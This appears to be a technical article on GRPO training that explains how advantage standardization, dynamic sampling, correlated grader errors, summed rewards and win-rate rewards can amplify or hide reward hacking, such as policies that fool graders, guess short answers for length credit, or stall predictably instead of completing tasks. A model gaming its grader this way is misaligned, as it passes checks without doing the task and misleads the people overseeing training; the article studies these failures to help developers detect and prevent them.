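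These percentages are only illustrations because GRPO rescales its rewards. Still, developers often choose weak KL penalties. The coding runs in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* used β = 0.001, and Li, Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty for Countdown-Code. *Right in the Right Way* found that stronger penalties limited reward gains.

The same static calculation is more encouraging for prompts the policy can already solve. If hacks and honest solutions both pass every time, Δ is zero and the optimum keeps them in their original proportions. A KL penalty could then keep hacks from crowding out honest solutions, even though the grader cannot distinguish the two.

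### How dynamic sampling removes saturated hacks from view

If each rollout in a group of G passes independently with probability p, the chance that all of them get the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance of an all-pass group and the second the chance of an all-fail group.

| Pass probability | Chance of a zero-variance group, G = 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.003% |
| 0.90 | 18.5% |
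| 0.95 | 44.0% |
| 0.99 | 85.1% |
| 0.999 | 98.4% |

At a pass probability of 0.99, only about 15% of groups still contribute to the reward-driven update, and more than 90% of those contain exactly one failure. The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Applying it to a dataset's average pass rate underestimates the share of groups with no variance, because some prompts are nearly always solved and others almost never. In Xin's rollouts, about 65% of groups had no variance, while the formula with the average pass rate gave 9%.

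DAPO, a variant of GRPO that ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers published in 2025, uses dynamic sampling to keep zero-variance groups out of the batch. It generates rollouts for more prompts than it needs, discards groups in which all or none of the rollouts passed, and continues until the batch is full. When every prompt has a pass probability of 0.99, it generates almost seven groups for each one it keeps.

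Discarding these groups removes nothing from the reward-driven gradient, but refilling the batch changes training. The update no longer shrinks as groups saturate, so the few remaining failures continue to receive strong negative advantages. If those failures are attempts to solve the task without the hack, dynamic sampling speeds up the final stage of the hack's spread.

The filter also changes what people see in the training batches. Suppose a hack has saturated 600 of 1,000 prompts and does not work on the other 400, where honest attempts sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The filter discards all 600 hacked groups, so an engineer who samples rollouts from the training batches finds a hack rate of zero, while the rate among all generated rollouts is 60%. The filter can also shift the pass rate. If every prompt has a pass probability of 0.99, the kept groups have a pass rate of 93%. Saving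 rewards and rollouts before filtering avoids both distortions.

Some methods filter prompts on the assumption that uniform success means mastery. *Stable-MM-R1* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 rollouts per prompt, calls prompts on which all of them succeed "mastered concepts", and then samples those prompts less often. Its software also reuses high-reward answers that the policy produces with high confidence as "stability anchors". This may be reasonable for the paper's visual reasoning problems, and it reports better average benchmark results than comparable open models. But if the policy had fooled the grader, the same rules would classify prompts as mastered when every rollout succeeded by hacking, and could reuse hacks from the remaining mixed groups as examples of success.

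### Grader errors that a whole group shares

Group averages are robust to noise, as people often argue, only if the grader's errors are independent. In that case, the other rollouts dilute the error from one misjudged rollout. But all the rollouts in a group come from one policy answering one prompt, so they may fail in the same way.

Xin measured how grader errors cluster within groups, using 24,998 groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to mathematics problems. Four rule-based graders, from exact text matching to one that accepted equivalent fractions and percentages, scored every answer. The within-group correlation of grader errors was 0.530, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means the grader was always right or always wrong about a whole group. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the group size by 1 + 7 × 0.530, so eight answers give about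 as much information about grader error as 1.7 independent ones.

The clustering depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was close to zero for answers with text units or percent signs, 0.469 for fractions and 0.685 for square roots. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher overall correlation, 0.657, from about 6,500 groups.

A high correlation does not prove that one rollout's error makes another's more likely. If a grader were always wrong on hard prompts and never on easy ones, the correlation would be 1 even if the errors were independent within each prompt. Xin does not separate this effect from the effect of shared answer formats. The cause matters little for the advantages, though. If the grader rejects eight correct answers because of their notation, or accepts eight hacks because of one loophole, centring removes the error along with the rest of the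 shared reward.

The study concerns notation, so it doesn't estimate how strongly hacks cluster, but it does suggest that a second grader of the same kind is a poor safeguard. Xin recomputed the advantages under each of the four graders, and even the two that differed most gave an advantage a different sign in only 0.83% of groups. The graders differed from human reviewers much more often. On 5,556 answers, chosen to include cases where the graders disagreed, exact matching agreed with the reviewers 75.9% of the time and a looser text match 89.5%.

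## How dividing by the spread turns trivial differences into strong signals

With a pass-or-fail reward, a group in which every answer fails contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. A small length penalty changes this because it gives the failures different rewards. GRPO divides the tiny differences between those rewards by an equally tiny standard deviation, so the advantages are as large as those in a group with right answers. Normalization can therefore lower quality as well as hide a drop in it.

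### Five wrong answers with a length penalty

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, studied this effect with a shaped reward:

r = correct − λ · min(length/512, 1)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, length is in characters, and λ is the largest possible penalty. Yu modelled the reward on a real incident in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7. With λ = 0.3, five wrong answers might score as follows.

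| Length in characters | Raw reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −0.05 | +0.125 | +1.41 |
| 192 | −0.11 | +0.06 | +0.71 |
| 299 | −0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| 405 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.71 |
| 512 or more | −0.30 | −0.125 | −1.41 |

The standard deviation is only about 0.09, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of +1.41. In a second group, with two right answers out of five and no length penalty, each right answer gets +1.22. The update therefore encourages the shortest wrong answer in the first group more strongly than a right answer in the second. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give advantages of +0.125 and +0.6.

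Reducing the penalty to λ = 0.03 would leave these advantages almost unchanged, because standardization removes the scale of the rewards. The Pref-GRPO paper, which introduces a method for training image generators, had already called such amplified gaps illusory advantages.

### Filtering on the wrong number

Dynamic sampling could remove all-fail groups before they harm training, but only if the filter compares correctness rather than the shaped reward. A filter that compares shaped rewards would keep a group of five wrong answers because the answers differ in length. In verl, an open-source training framework, engineers can choose which quantity the filter compares.

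Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for 40 steps with 32 prompts per step and five rollouts per prompt. The three versions differed only in which groups of rollouts had their advantages set to zero: none, those with equal shaped rewards, or those with all answers right or all wrong. Accuracy on held-out problems started at about 0.715 and, averaged over four runs, ended at 0.080 without a filter, 0.040 with the shaped-reward filter and 0.754 with the correctness filter. In the two versions that collapsed, the final answers were roughly 3 to 18 tokens long.

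While training was still healthy, the shaped-reward filter removed about two of the 32 groups per batch, and the correctness filter removed 16 to 24.

The collapsed policies also did worse on their training reward. The average reward was about 0.42 at the start (an accuracy of 0.715 minus the full 0.3 penalty for length) and less than 0.1 after the collapse, when accuracy was below 0.1 and there was almost no penalty. Dividing each group's rewards by their spread had given so much weight to groups where every answer failed that the updates no longer favored a higher average reward. The gradient didn't include the raw reward level, but logging it would have shown the fall.

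Dynamic sampling also replaces the groups it discards, which setting advantages to zero does not do. Yu therefore repeated the comparison with verl's DAPO trainer, changing only the filter setting. When the filter used the shaped reward, accuracy fell from 0.716 to 0.160 with no error message, and the trainer never had to generate extra prompts to refill a batch. When the filter used correctness, accuracy rose from 0.714 to 0.763, and the trainer refilled the batch in 29 of 40 steps. DAPO's published recipe filters on correctness, so the risk comes from changing the recipe.

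Yu also varied the task, the model size and the training method. The final accuracies below come from single runs, except those in the first row, which are averages over four runs.

| Setting | No filter | Shaped-reward filter | Correctness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B, GRPO | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.754 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, GSPO | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.734 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, no division | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
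| MATH, 1.5B, GRPO | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| MATH, 7B, GRPO | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.647 |
| MATH, 7B, no division | 0.675 | 0.639 | 0.665 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, GRPO, longer failures score higher | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.754 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B, GRPO, well-formatted failures score higher | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.769 |

On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model started at about 0.52 and learned under all three filter settings once Yu dropped the division. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the division contributes to the collapse. Varying λ from 0.1 to 0.5 on GSM8K made little difference, and the two unsafe versions always ended at 0.08 or lower.

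The last two rows limit how far the result extends. Amplification also occurs when longer or better-formatted failures score higher, but those policies did not collapse within 40 steps. Yu suggests that a policy can pad or format an answer without losing it, whereas extreme shortening deletes it. The result also depends on the number of all-fail groups. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 0.913 on GSM8K and produced at most one all-fail group per batch in a test run, so there was little to amplify. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and Yu trained small added weight matrices instead of the full models. Three of the four runs in the main comparison shared a random seed.

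### Agents that learned to be predictable

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) found a similar failure in agents. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task. The agent earned 10 points for success and none for failure. Because successes were rare, Wang added a reward at every step. The policy predicted its next observation, a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent earned 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. These rewards total at most 0.1 points over an attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

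All eleven runs that combined this reward with ordinary division by the group's spread collapsed, across models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, the agent ended up predicting correctly every time, but it used all 50 steps in each attempt and never completed a task. It had learned to stay where it could predict what came next.

Wang's first proposition explains why such a small reward had so much influence. In an all-fail group, attempt i has a total reward of

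R_i = C + λs_i − p_i

where C is the task reward that all the attempts share, s_i is the accumulated prediction term and p_i is the penalty for invalid actions. Centring removes C. If the prediction term accounts for nearly all the remaining spread, standardization gives

A_i ≈ (s_i − mean of s) / (std of s)

and λ has disappeared. If the invalid-action penalties dominate instead, the prediction term drops out and λ disappears with it. The size of λ affects the advantages only when the two spreads are comparable.

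The software made the amplification worse by standardizing individual steps instead of whole attempts, so a group of four attempts could contain 200 values. With the sample standard deviation, the largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages of about ±7 to ±9 in all-fail groups with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 0% or 1% in all three runs. Without the division, the advantages were about ±0.1.

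The next table compares remedies for the 4-billion-parameter model. The training column shows the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 attempts, and the final column shows the results of a separate test on 140 tasks.

| Training setup | During training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward, with division | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, with division | 1.0% | 0.7% |
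| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups removed | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction and task rewards normalized separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Prediction reward withdrawn early | 40.1% | Not reported |

Dropping the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no measurable benefit. A second run with separate normalization reached 42.2% during training and 32.1% on the final test. Wang also tried removing the division 70 steps after a policy had collapsed, but success was 0% in all eleven later checks. A policy that never succeeds gets no task reward to learn from, with or without the division.

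Amplification alone does not seem to explain the complete collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% instead of zero. The agent could not increase this noise by changing its behaviour, though it could increase the prediction reward that way. In the ordinary runs, the division also amplified a small invalid-action penalty without causing a collapse.

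The failure occurred even without strict all-fail groups, because the task scores varied little compared with the prediction term. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site that awards partial credit, success was 60.4% without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it. Removing the division by the spread brought success back to 59.4%.

Wang registered predictions before the relevant runs finished, which makes the tests more credible than explanations fitted to the results afterwards. But most setups had only one run, and all the main experiments used Qwen3 models and one agent framework.

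### Graded scores and forecasts

The same amplification can distort an accurate reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained recommendation models with a reward equal to the share of survey respondents who had named an item. If only one list in a group contained a named item, that list got the same advantage whether one of 40 respondents or all 40 named it. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally with a control on list length, and dividing by the group's spread helped, so they describe the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

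Dividing by the spread distorts forecasting rewards in a subtler way. The Brier score penalizes the squared error of a probability forecast, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the rollouts' forecasts differ slightly around 80%. A forecast one percentage point higher scores about 0.004 better if the event happens and about 0.016 worse if it doesn't. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the two effects cancel on average and 80% remains the best forecast.

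All the rollouts in a group forecast the same event, so each group is scored against only one outcome. Dividing by the group's spread makes reward differences of 0.004 and 0.016 count equally. Training then pushes the forecast up four times as often as down, so it drifts towards 100%.

*AlphaBet* (2026) tested this by training Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air with the Brier score and with a logarithmic score. With either one, dividing by the spread made the forecasts too extreme and steadily worsened both scores. The answer the model rated most likely was right about as often as before, so a chart of accuracy alone would not have shown the problem.

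### Rewards with several parts

Developers often add several rewards, such as correctness, format and length, before normalizing the total. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which rewards a rollout received, and dividing by the spread also hides how large the total was.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of dividing by the spread, using two pass-or-fail rewards and groups of two rollouts. Total rewards of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If one rollout fails both requirements, the other gets the same advantage whether it satisfies one or both.

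Suppose the reward adds one point for a right answer and one point for a short answer. A group of eight contains one long right answer, five short wrong answers and two long wrong answers. Six rollouts have a total of 1 and get an advantage of +0.58 each, while the two long wrong answers get −1.73. The right answer is reinforced no more than a short wrong one. If all seven wrong answers are short, every rollout has a total of 1 and every advantage is zero, just as in an all-pass group.

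One proposed solution is to standardize each reward separately and add the results. In the group with five short guesses, the right answer then gets +1.35 and each guess gets +0.40. But the five guesses together get +1.98, so the update still reinforces guessing more in total than the right answer. In the group with seven short guesses, the right answer gets +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for length, so its total is again zero.

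Standardizing each reward separately does solve a different problem, because otherwise the most variable reward can dominate the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara et al., 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing the rewards separately makes both 0.71. Dropping the division by the standard deviation from ordinary GRPO leaves them at 0.20 and 0.98, because it doesn't change the sum.

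Their translation experiments show what can happen when one reward dominates. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote easy English instead of Japanese. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 14.7% of the original model's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, and GRPO without the division raised it to 70.7%, but standardizing each reward separately lowered it to 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for answering in the wrong language reduced the figure to 1.2% or less under all three methods, so fixing the reward worked at least as well as changing the normalization.

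GDPO also standardizes each reward separately, then standardizes their sum over the batch. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a tool-calling task, using five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also trained mathematics models to keep their responses under 4,000 tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO but only to 29.4% with GDPO.

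### When the sum itself favours the wrong behaviour

Standardizing the two rewards separately failed in experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, where a response earned one point for correctness and one for staying under 200 tokens. Each cell below lists pass@4 on held-out problems, then the average length in tokens.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140, 479 tokens | 0.076, 497 tokens |
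| Correctness only | 0.481, 328 tokens | 0.634, 310 tokens |
| Sum, GRPO | 0.138, 9 tokens | 0.220, 9 tokens |
| Sum, no division | 0.174, 29 tokens | 0.212, 9 tokens |
| Rewards standardized separately | 0.151, 9 tokens | 0.217, 9 tokens |
| Length credit only for right answers | 0.453, 220 tokens | 0.581, 175 tokens |

Dropping the division made almost no difference here, because guessing earns a higher summed reward on average. Suppose a short guess always earns the length point but is never correct, while a full solution is never short and is correct with probability ρ. The guess earns 1 and the solution earns ρ on average, so guessing earns more unless ρ = 1. More generally, if a share η of answers earns both points whichever strategy the policy uses, guessing earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more on average. The average total reward can therefore rise while correctness falls, and people monitoring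 the run would see this only if they logged the two rewards separately.

In Yu's experiment, by contrast, the average shaped reward favoured solving the problems, but dividing by the spread overrode that incentive. That is why the same remedy worked in one case and failed in the other.

A theoretical calculation by Li, Woo and colleagues also helps reconcile their results with those for MO-GRPO and GDPO. They simulated separate standardization with groups of eight. When full solutions were right 90% of the time, separate standardization could preserve the solving strategy only if more than 18% of answers earned both points. When solutions were right 75% of the time or less, an established solving strategy remained vulnerable to guessing at every share of double-scoring answers they tested, up to 60%. Many more correct solutions fit within 4,000 tokens than within 200, so GDPO's task was probably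 an easier case.

Lowering the weight of the length reward does not reliably solve the problem either. If no rollout in a group is right, dividing by the spread cancels the weight, as it did λ in Wang's all-fail groups. When Li, Woo and colleagues weighted correctness at 0.9 and length at 0.1, pass@4 still fell to about 0.2 for both models. When they rewarded negative final answers, which are right on only about 5% of problems, the same weighting protected the 4-billion-parameter model but not the smaller one.

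### What each remedy gives up

Dropping the division is the simplest protection when tiny extra rewards are the problem. Comparisons from Khatri and colleagues and *Magistral* suggest that this does little harm with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards, but it can hurt when rewards have several parts. In the tool-calling experiment, the model trained without the division scored 0% on the required format, compared with 76.3% for the model trained with GRPO. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so groups that differed only in format may have had too little influence.

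Ge and colleagues argue that a small spread makes a larger training step safe. Their argument applies mainly to pass-or-fail rewards, where a small spread means the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. In Yu's and Wang's all-fail groups, the spread was small because someone had chosen a small coefficient.

Liu, Liu and colleagues prefer a hybrid that divides by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. If that deviation is 0.5, Yu's shortest wrong answer gets +0.25 instead of +1.41. This helps only when other groups have a larger spread. If every group in the batch fails, the batch's standard deviation becomes tiny too and the amplification returns. Dropping the division altogether has a similar weakness, because AdamW largely cancels a scale that all the groups share.

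Filtering on correctness keeps the benefits of dividing by the spread in groups that contain both passes and failures. However, it requires a clear pass-or-fail outcome, which tasks with partial credit may lack. Refilling the batches also takes computing time. In Yu's DAPO comparison, the correctness filter required 69 rounds of generation instead of 40. Wang's experiment removed all-fail groups without replacing them, which discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. This loss of samples may explain why success stayed below the level reached without the division.

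A correctness filter also depends on the grader. Yu randomly reversed 5% and then 15% of the correctness labels, and accuracy still ended at about 0.75 after correcting for the false labels. But those errors were independent, and Xin's measurements suggest that real graders often misjudge a whole group in the same way, which Yu did not test.

Standardizing each reward separately prevents a reward with a large scale from dominating, but it gives every reward equal influence unless developers add weights. Ichihara and colleagues warn that this is unsuitable when one goal, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style. Standardizing can also amplify a reward that barely varies, which is a plausible reason for the poor results of Wang's agents. In *MO-GRPO*'s Japanese experiment, calculating each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance from older data and keeping them fixed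 also prevented hacking, with slightly lower scores. A fixed scale preserves changes in the reward level until the later centring step, but it needs an extra pass over the data and can become unstable when the text comes from a different domain.

When the summed reward favoured guessing, giving credit for length only if the answer was right worked best. Li, Woo and colleagues' version gives 0 to every wrong answer, 0.5 to a long right answer and 1 to a short right answer. Compared with training on correctness alone, it shortened answers by 33% to 44% but lowered pass@4 by three to five percentage points. Liu, Dong and colleagues found a similar benefit with GDPO. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task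 reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a wrong answer with a reward of zero stays at zero.

These designs remove the length signal from all-fail groups but leave it in all-pass groups, where GRPO can amplify small length differences between correct answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this risk in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, where they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers. In one run, accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 88.8% to 84.4% while length fell by 59%. With a different random seed, accuracy fell to 59.6%.

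When the length term also applied to wrong answers, all three runs collapsed, even with a weight of only 0.01. This fits the amplification account, but the comparison is weak because one of the two runs without that term also collapsed. The paper's printed formula penalizes short wrong answers most, but its explanation assumes that long ones are penalized most. Standardization also caps the advantages at about 3.9 in a group of 16, so they cannot grow without limit as the paper suggests.

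## Rewards that only compare answers with each other

Tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report have no correct answer for a program to check. Developers can ask a judge model to score each answer separately, but the scores are often close together, and dividing by the group's spread magnifies the small gaps. Some developers therefore have the judge compare the answers in a group and use the results as the reward, which leaves no absolute score to log.

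### Why the average win rate is always one half

In the simplest scheme, the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt. An answer's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

w_i = (wins of answer i) / (G − 1)

The judge compares each answer in a group of G with the G − 1 others. Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so an answer wins (G − 1)/2 comparisons on average, a win rate of 1/2. This average is the same whether the answers are excellent or terrible, and even if the judge picks winners at random.

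Suppose a policy answers one prompt four times at step 100 and four times at step 1,000. An expert grades each answer from 0 to 1, and the judge always picks the better answer in each pair.

| Place in group | Quality, step 100 | Quality, step 1,000 | Win rate, both steps | Advantage, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
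| Third | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.00 | −1.34 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 |

Average quality falls by almost two-thirds, but the rewards are identical. The win rates also don't show how far apart the answers are. At step 1,000 the first answer is far ahead of three nearly equal ones, and GRPO would have turned the expert's grades into advantages of +1.73, −0.50, −0.58 and −0.65.

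The spread of the win rates is little guide to quality either. If the judge's verdicts form a consistent order, the win rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.37 for four answers and 0.33 for eight. The spread shrinks when verdicts are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Ties can change the average win rate. The formula used to train agents in *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as a win for neither answer, so a falling average would mean more ties.

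Knockout tournaments have the same limitation. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight answers per prompt. In one version, answers meet in pairs, winners earn a point and advance, and the software rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. After a single tournament, four answers have 0 points, two have 1, the runner-up has 2 and the winner has 3, so the rescaled average is always 0.29. The reward also includes one point for correct formatting, so its average could climb from 0.29 to 1.29 as the model learned the format, whatever happened to the content.

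Yang and colleagues warn that their reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence. They use it only to check that the reward computation works, and they measure progress on a separate benchmark.

### The arbitrary zero of preference models

A reward model trained on human preferences does give each answer its own score, but the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Most such models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into a probability that people prefer the first:

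P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that the difference in quality between two answers follows a logistic distribution centred on r_A − r_B. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Scores of 2.0 and 0.6 imply that about 80% of people prefer the first answer, and so do scores of −3.0 and −4.4, because the gap is 1.4 in both cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns that a single score has no intrinsic meaning as a probability, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step.

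If a reward model is trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to its scores for each prompt doesn't change how well it fits the preference data. So an average score of 2 on coding prompts and −3 on poetry prompts doesn't show that the policy is better at coding. This is also an argument for centring rewards within each prompt's group of answers, which removes these constants, rather than standardizing across a batch.

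Retraining the reward model can move the zero again, so a jump in the reward curve when the new version is swapped in may have nothing to do with the policy. The scale can change too. Training pushes scores to grow without limit only when annotators always agree. *From Absolute to Relative* argues that scores must grow this way because the training loss keeps falling as the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer grows, but if 20% of annotators prefer the other answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.39. Engineers can measure the effect of a swap by scoring the same saved answers with both versions.

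While the reward model stays fixed, however, changes in its scores on the same prompt are meaningful because the constant cancels. If the score falls by 1, the model predicts that people would prefer the old answer to the new one about 73% of the time. The prediction may be wrong if the policy has learned to exploit the model's errors, but people can still log and check the score.

A win rate lacks this property because the opponents change along with the policy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the log-odds of an answer winning are at least its Bradley-Terry reward minus a constant that depends on its opponents. If the opponents are the policy's own current answers and every reward rises by 1, the constant also rises by 1, so the bound stays the same. Comparing the policy's answers with frozen reference answers avoids this.

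### The case for comparing answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring each answer separately becomes less useful as a policy improves, because the answers grow more alike and a judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. When the team had a judge score the same answers repeatedly, the random variation in its scores was about as large as the differences between answers. A judge that sees two answers together only has to decide which is better.

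Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons. *ArenaRL* reduces the number by first comparing each answer with one that the current policy generates by always choosing the most likely next token. The results determine the pairings for a knockout tournament. The paper calls this extra answer a "quality anchor", but it can't serve as a fixed standard because it gets better or worse with the policy.

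In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested win rates as a remedy for reward hacking. They first trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using reward models that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. They traced both failures to "illusory advantages", the amplified score gaps described earlier. They then used a model that picks the better of two images, and rewarded each image with its win rate in a group of eight.

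The table compares the trained generators on two tests of how well images match their prompts and on an automatic aesthetic score that no run used as a reward.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
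| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

The fourth row keeps the same grader and changes only the form of the reward, from scores to comparisons. Wang and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which is their best evidence that comparison itself helps. But this change accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench over training on UnifiedReward scores. The other 5.1 points came with the switch to the pairwise model.

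Their explanation is also incomplete. Converting scores to win rates does not remove tiny gaps, because an image that scores 0.001 higher than another still gets full credit for the win. The conversion does limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, a single extreme score can produce an advantage of up to 2.65 under GRPO, while the highest of eight evenly spaced win rates produces only 1.53.

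The generator trained on HPSv2 made visibly oversaturated images, yet it scored higher than the original model on the aesthetic measure and on two other independent quality scorers. The pairwise version's high scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence on their own that hacking has stopped. The UniGenBench results are more informative because scores on that test did decline with HPSv2.

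### Ranking answers by quality and correctness

Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), the method in *From Absolute to Relative*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, ranks all the answers in a group. It has two versions. The pure version gives the best answer 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced rewards in between, so the average is again one half:

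reward = (number of ranks − rank) / (number of ranks − 1)

The hybrid version is for tasks with a checkable result. It starts from the pass-or-fail score and adds a bonus that depends on rank:

reward = pass-or-fail score + 0.1 × tanh(number of ranks / rank − 1)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.1. With eight distinct ranks, the bonuses always average about 0.059. The average reward is then the pass rate plus about 0.059, so developers who can check answers can use rankings and still see the absolute level of performance in the logs.

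The ranking lets RLRR learn from groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails. With ordinary GRPO, the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40% late in training. On eight mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% with GRPO, 55.4% with the hybrid reward and 55.5% with the pure one. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.9%, 65.9% and 64.1%. Even the pure version used correctness, because the software placed every correct answer above every wrong one before computing the rewards.

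Two further experiments suggest that the ranking model's quality scores contributed only part of the improvement. In one, the team still ranked correct answers above wrong ones but ordered the answers within each category at random. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking model, so more than two-thirds of the gain needed no information about quality beyond correctness. In the other, GRPO matched RLRR at 55.4% when the team increased the group size from 8 to 16, probably because the answers in a larger group are less likely to all get the same result.

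On writing tasks, where no program can check the answers, a grader built for comparison helped much more than converting an ordinary grader's scores, as it did in *Pref-GRPO*. Converting the scores of two existing reward models to ranks raised the score on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 for one model and from 73.1 to 74.7 for the other. Training with a new model that ranks several answers together gave a score of 81.3.

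*From Absolute to Relative* also tested replacing the group's average reward with a fixed baseline, 0.5 for GRPO. Training became unstable and performance dropped significantly, which supports keeping the reward level out of the update.

### A side-by-side judge in practice

RULER is a reward function in ART, an open-source framework for training agents from the company OpenPipe. According to OpenPipe's *RULER* documentation, a judge model reads all the attempts at a task together and gives each a score from 0 to 1, which GRPO uses directly as the reward. OpenPipe recommends four to eight attempts per group because very large groups can confuse the judge. Weights & Biases offers RULER in a hosted training service, and its *RULER* page advertises that the function matched or beat handcrafted rewards on three of four benchmarks.

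The documentation justifies the design by saying that GRPO needs only relative scores. It also says that only the rankings matter, which is slightly wrong, because GRPO uses the relative sizes of the gaps between scores too. In the documentation's example, three attempts at a computer joke get 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Three much better jokes could get the same scores if the judge spread them across the scale in the same way.

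Unlike a win rate, a RULER score has no fixed average, so its reward curve can move, which makes it easier to misread. The curve might rise because the attempts are better or because the scoring of similar attempts has become more generous, and it might stay flat while the attempts improve. Very low scores for every attempt can still be a useful warning. The documentation advises users who see them to check that the system prompt defines the task and that the agent is attempting it.

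Users can keep an absolute measure alongside the judge's scores. If their code assigns a reward before RULER runs, the software preserves it as "independent_reward". OpenPipe's *Tracking Metrics* explains that ART automatically logs the average training reward, its standard deviation and the validation reward. If RULER supplies all the rewards, those three charts show only relative scores. One extra line of code can record whether each attempt was correct, and ART then charts the average separately, which gives users a better measure of progress.

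### What comparison does not prevent

Comparing answers with each other protects training when a judge starts giving every answer a higher score or changes the scale of its scores, but GRPO's standardization already removes both effects. Comparison improves on standardization by limiting the influence of outliers and, with a suitable judge, by distinguishing similar answers more accurately.

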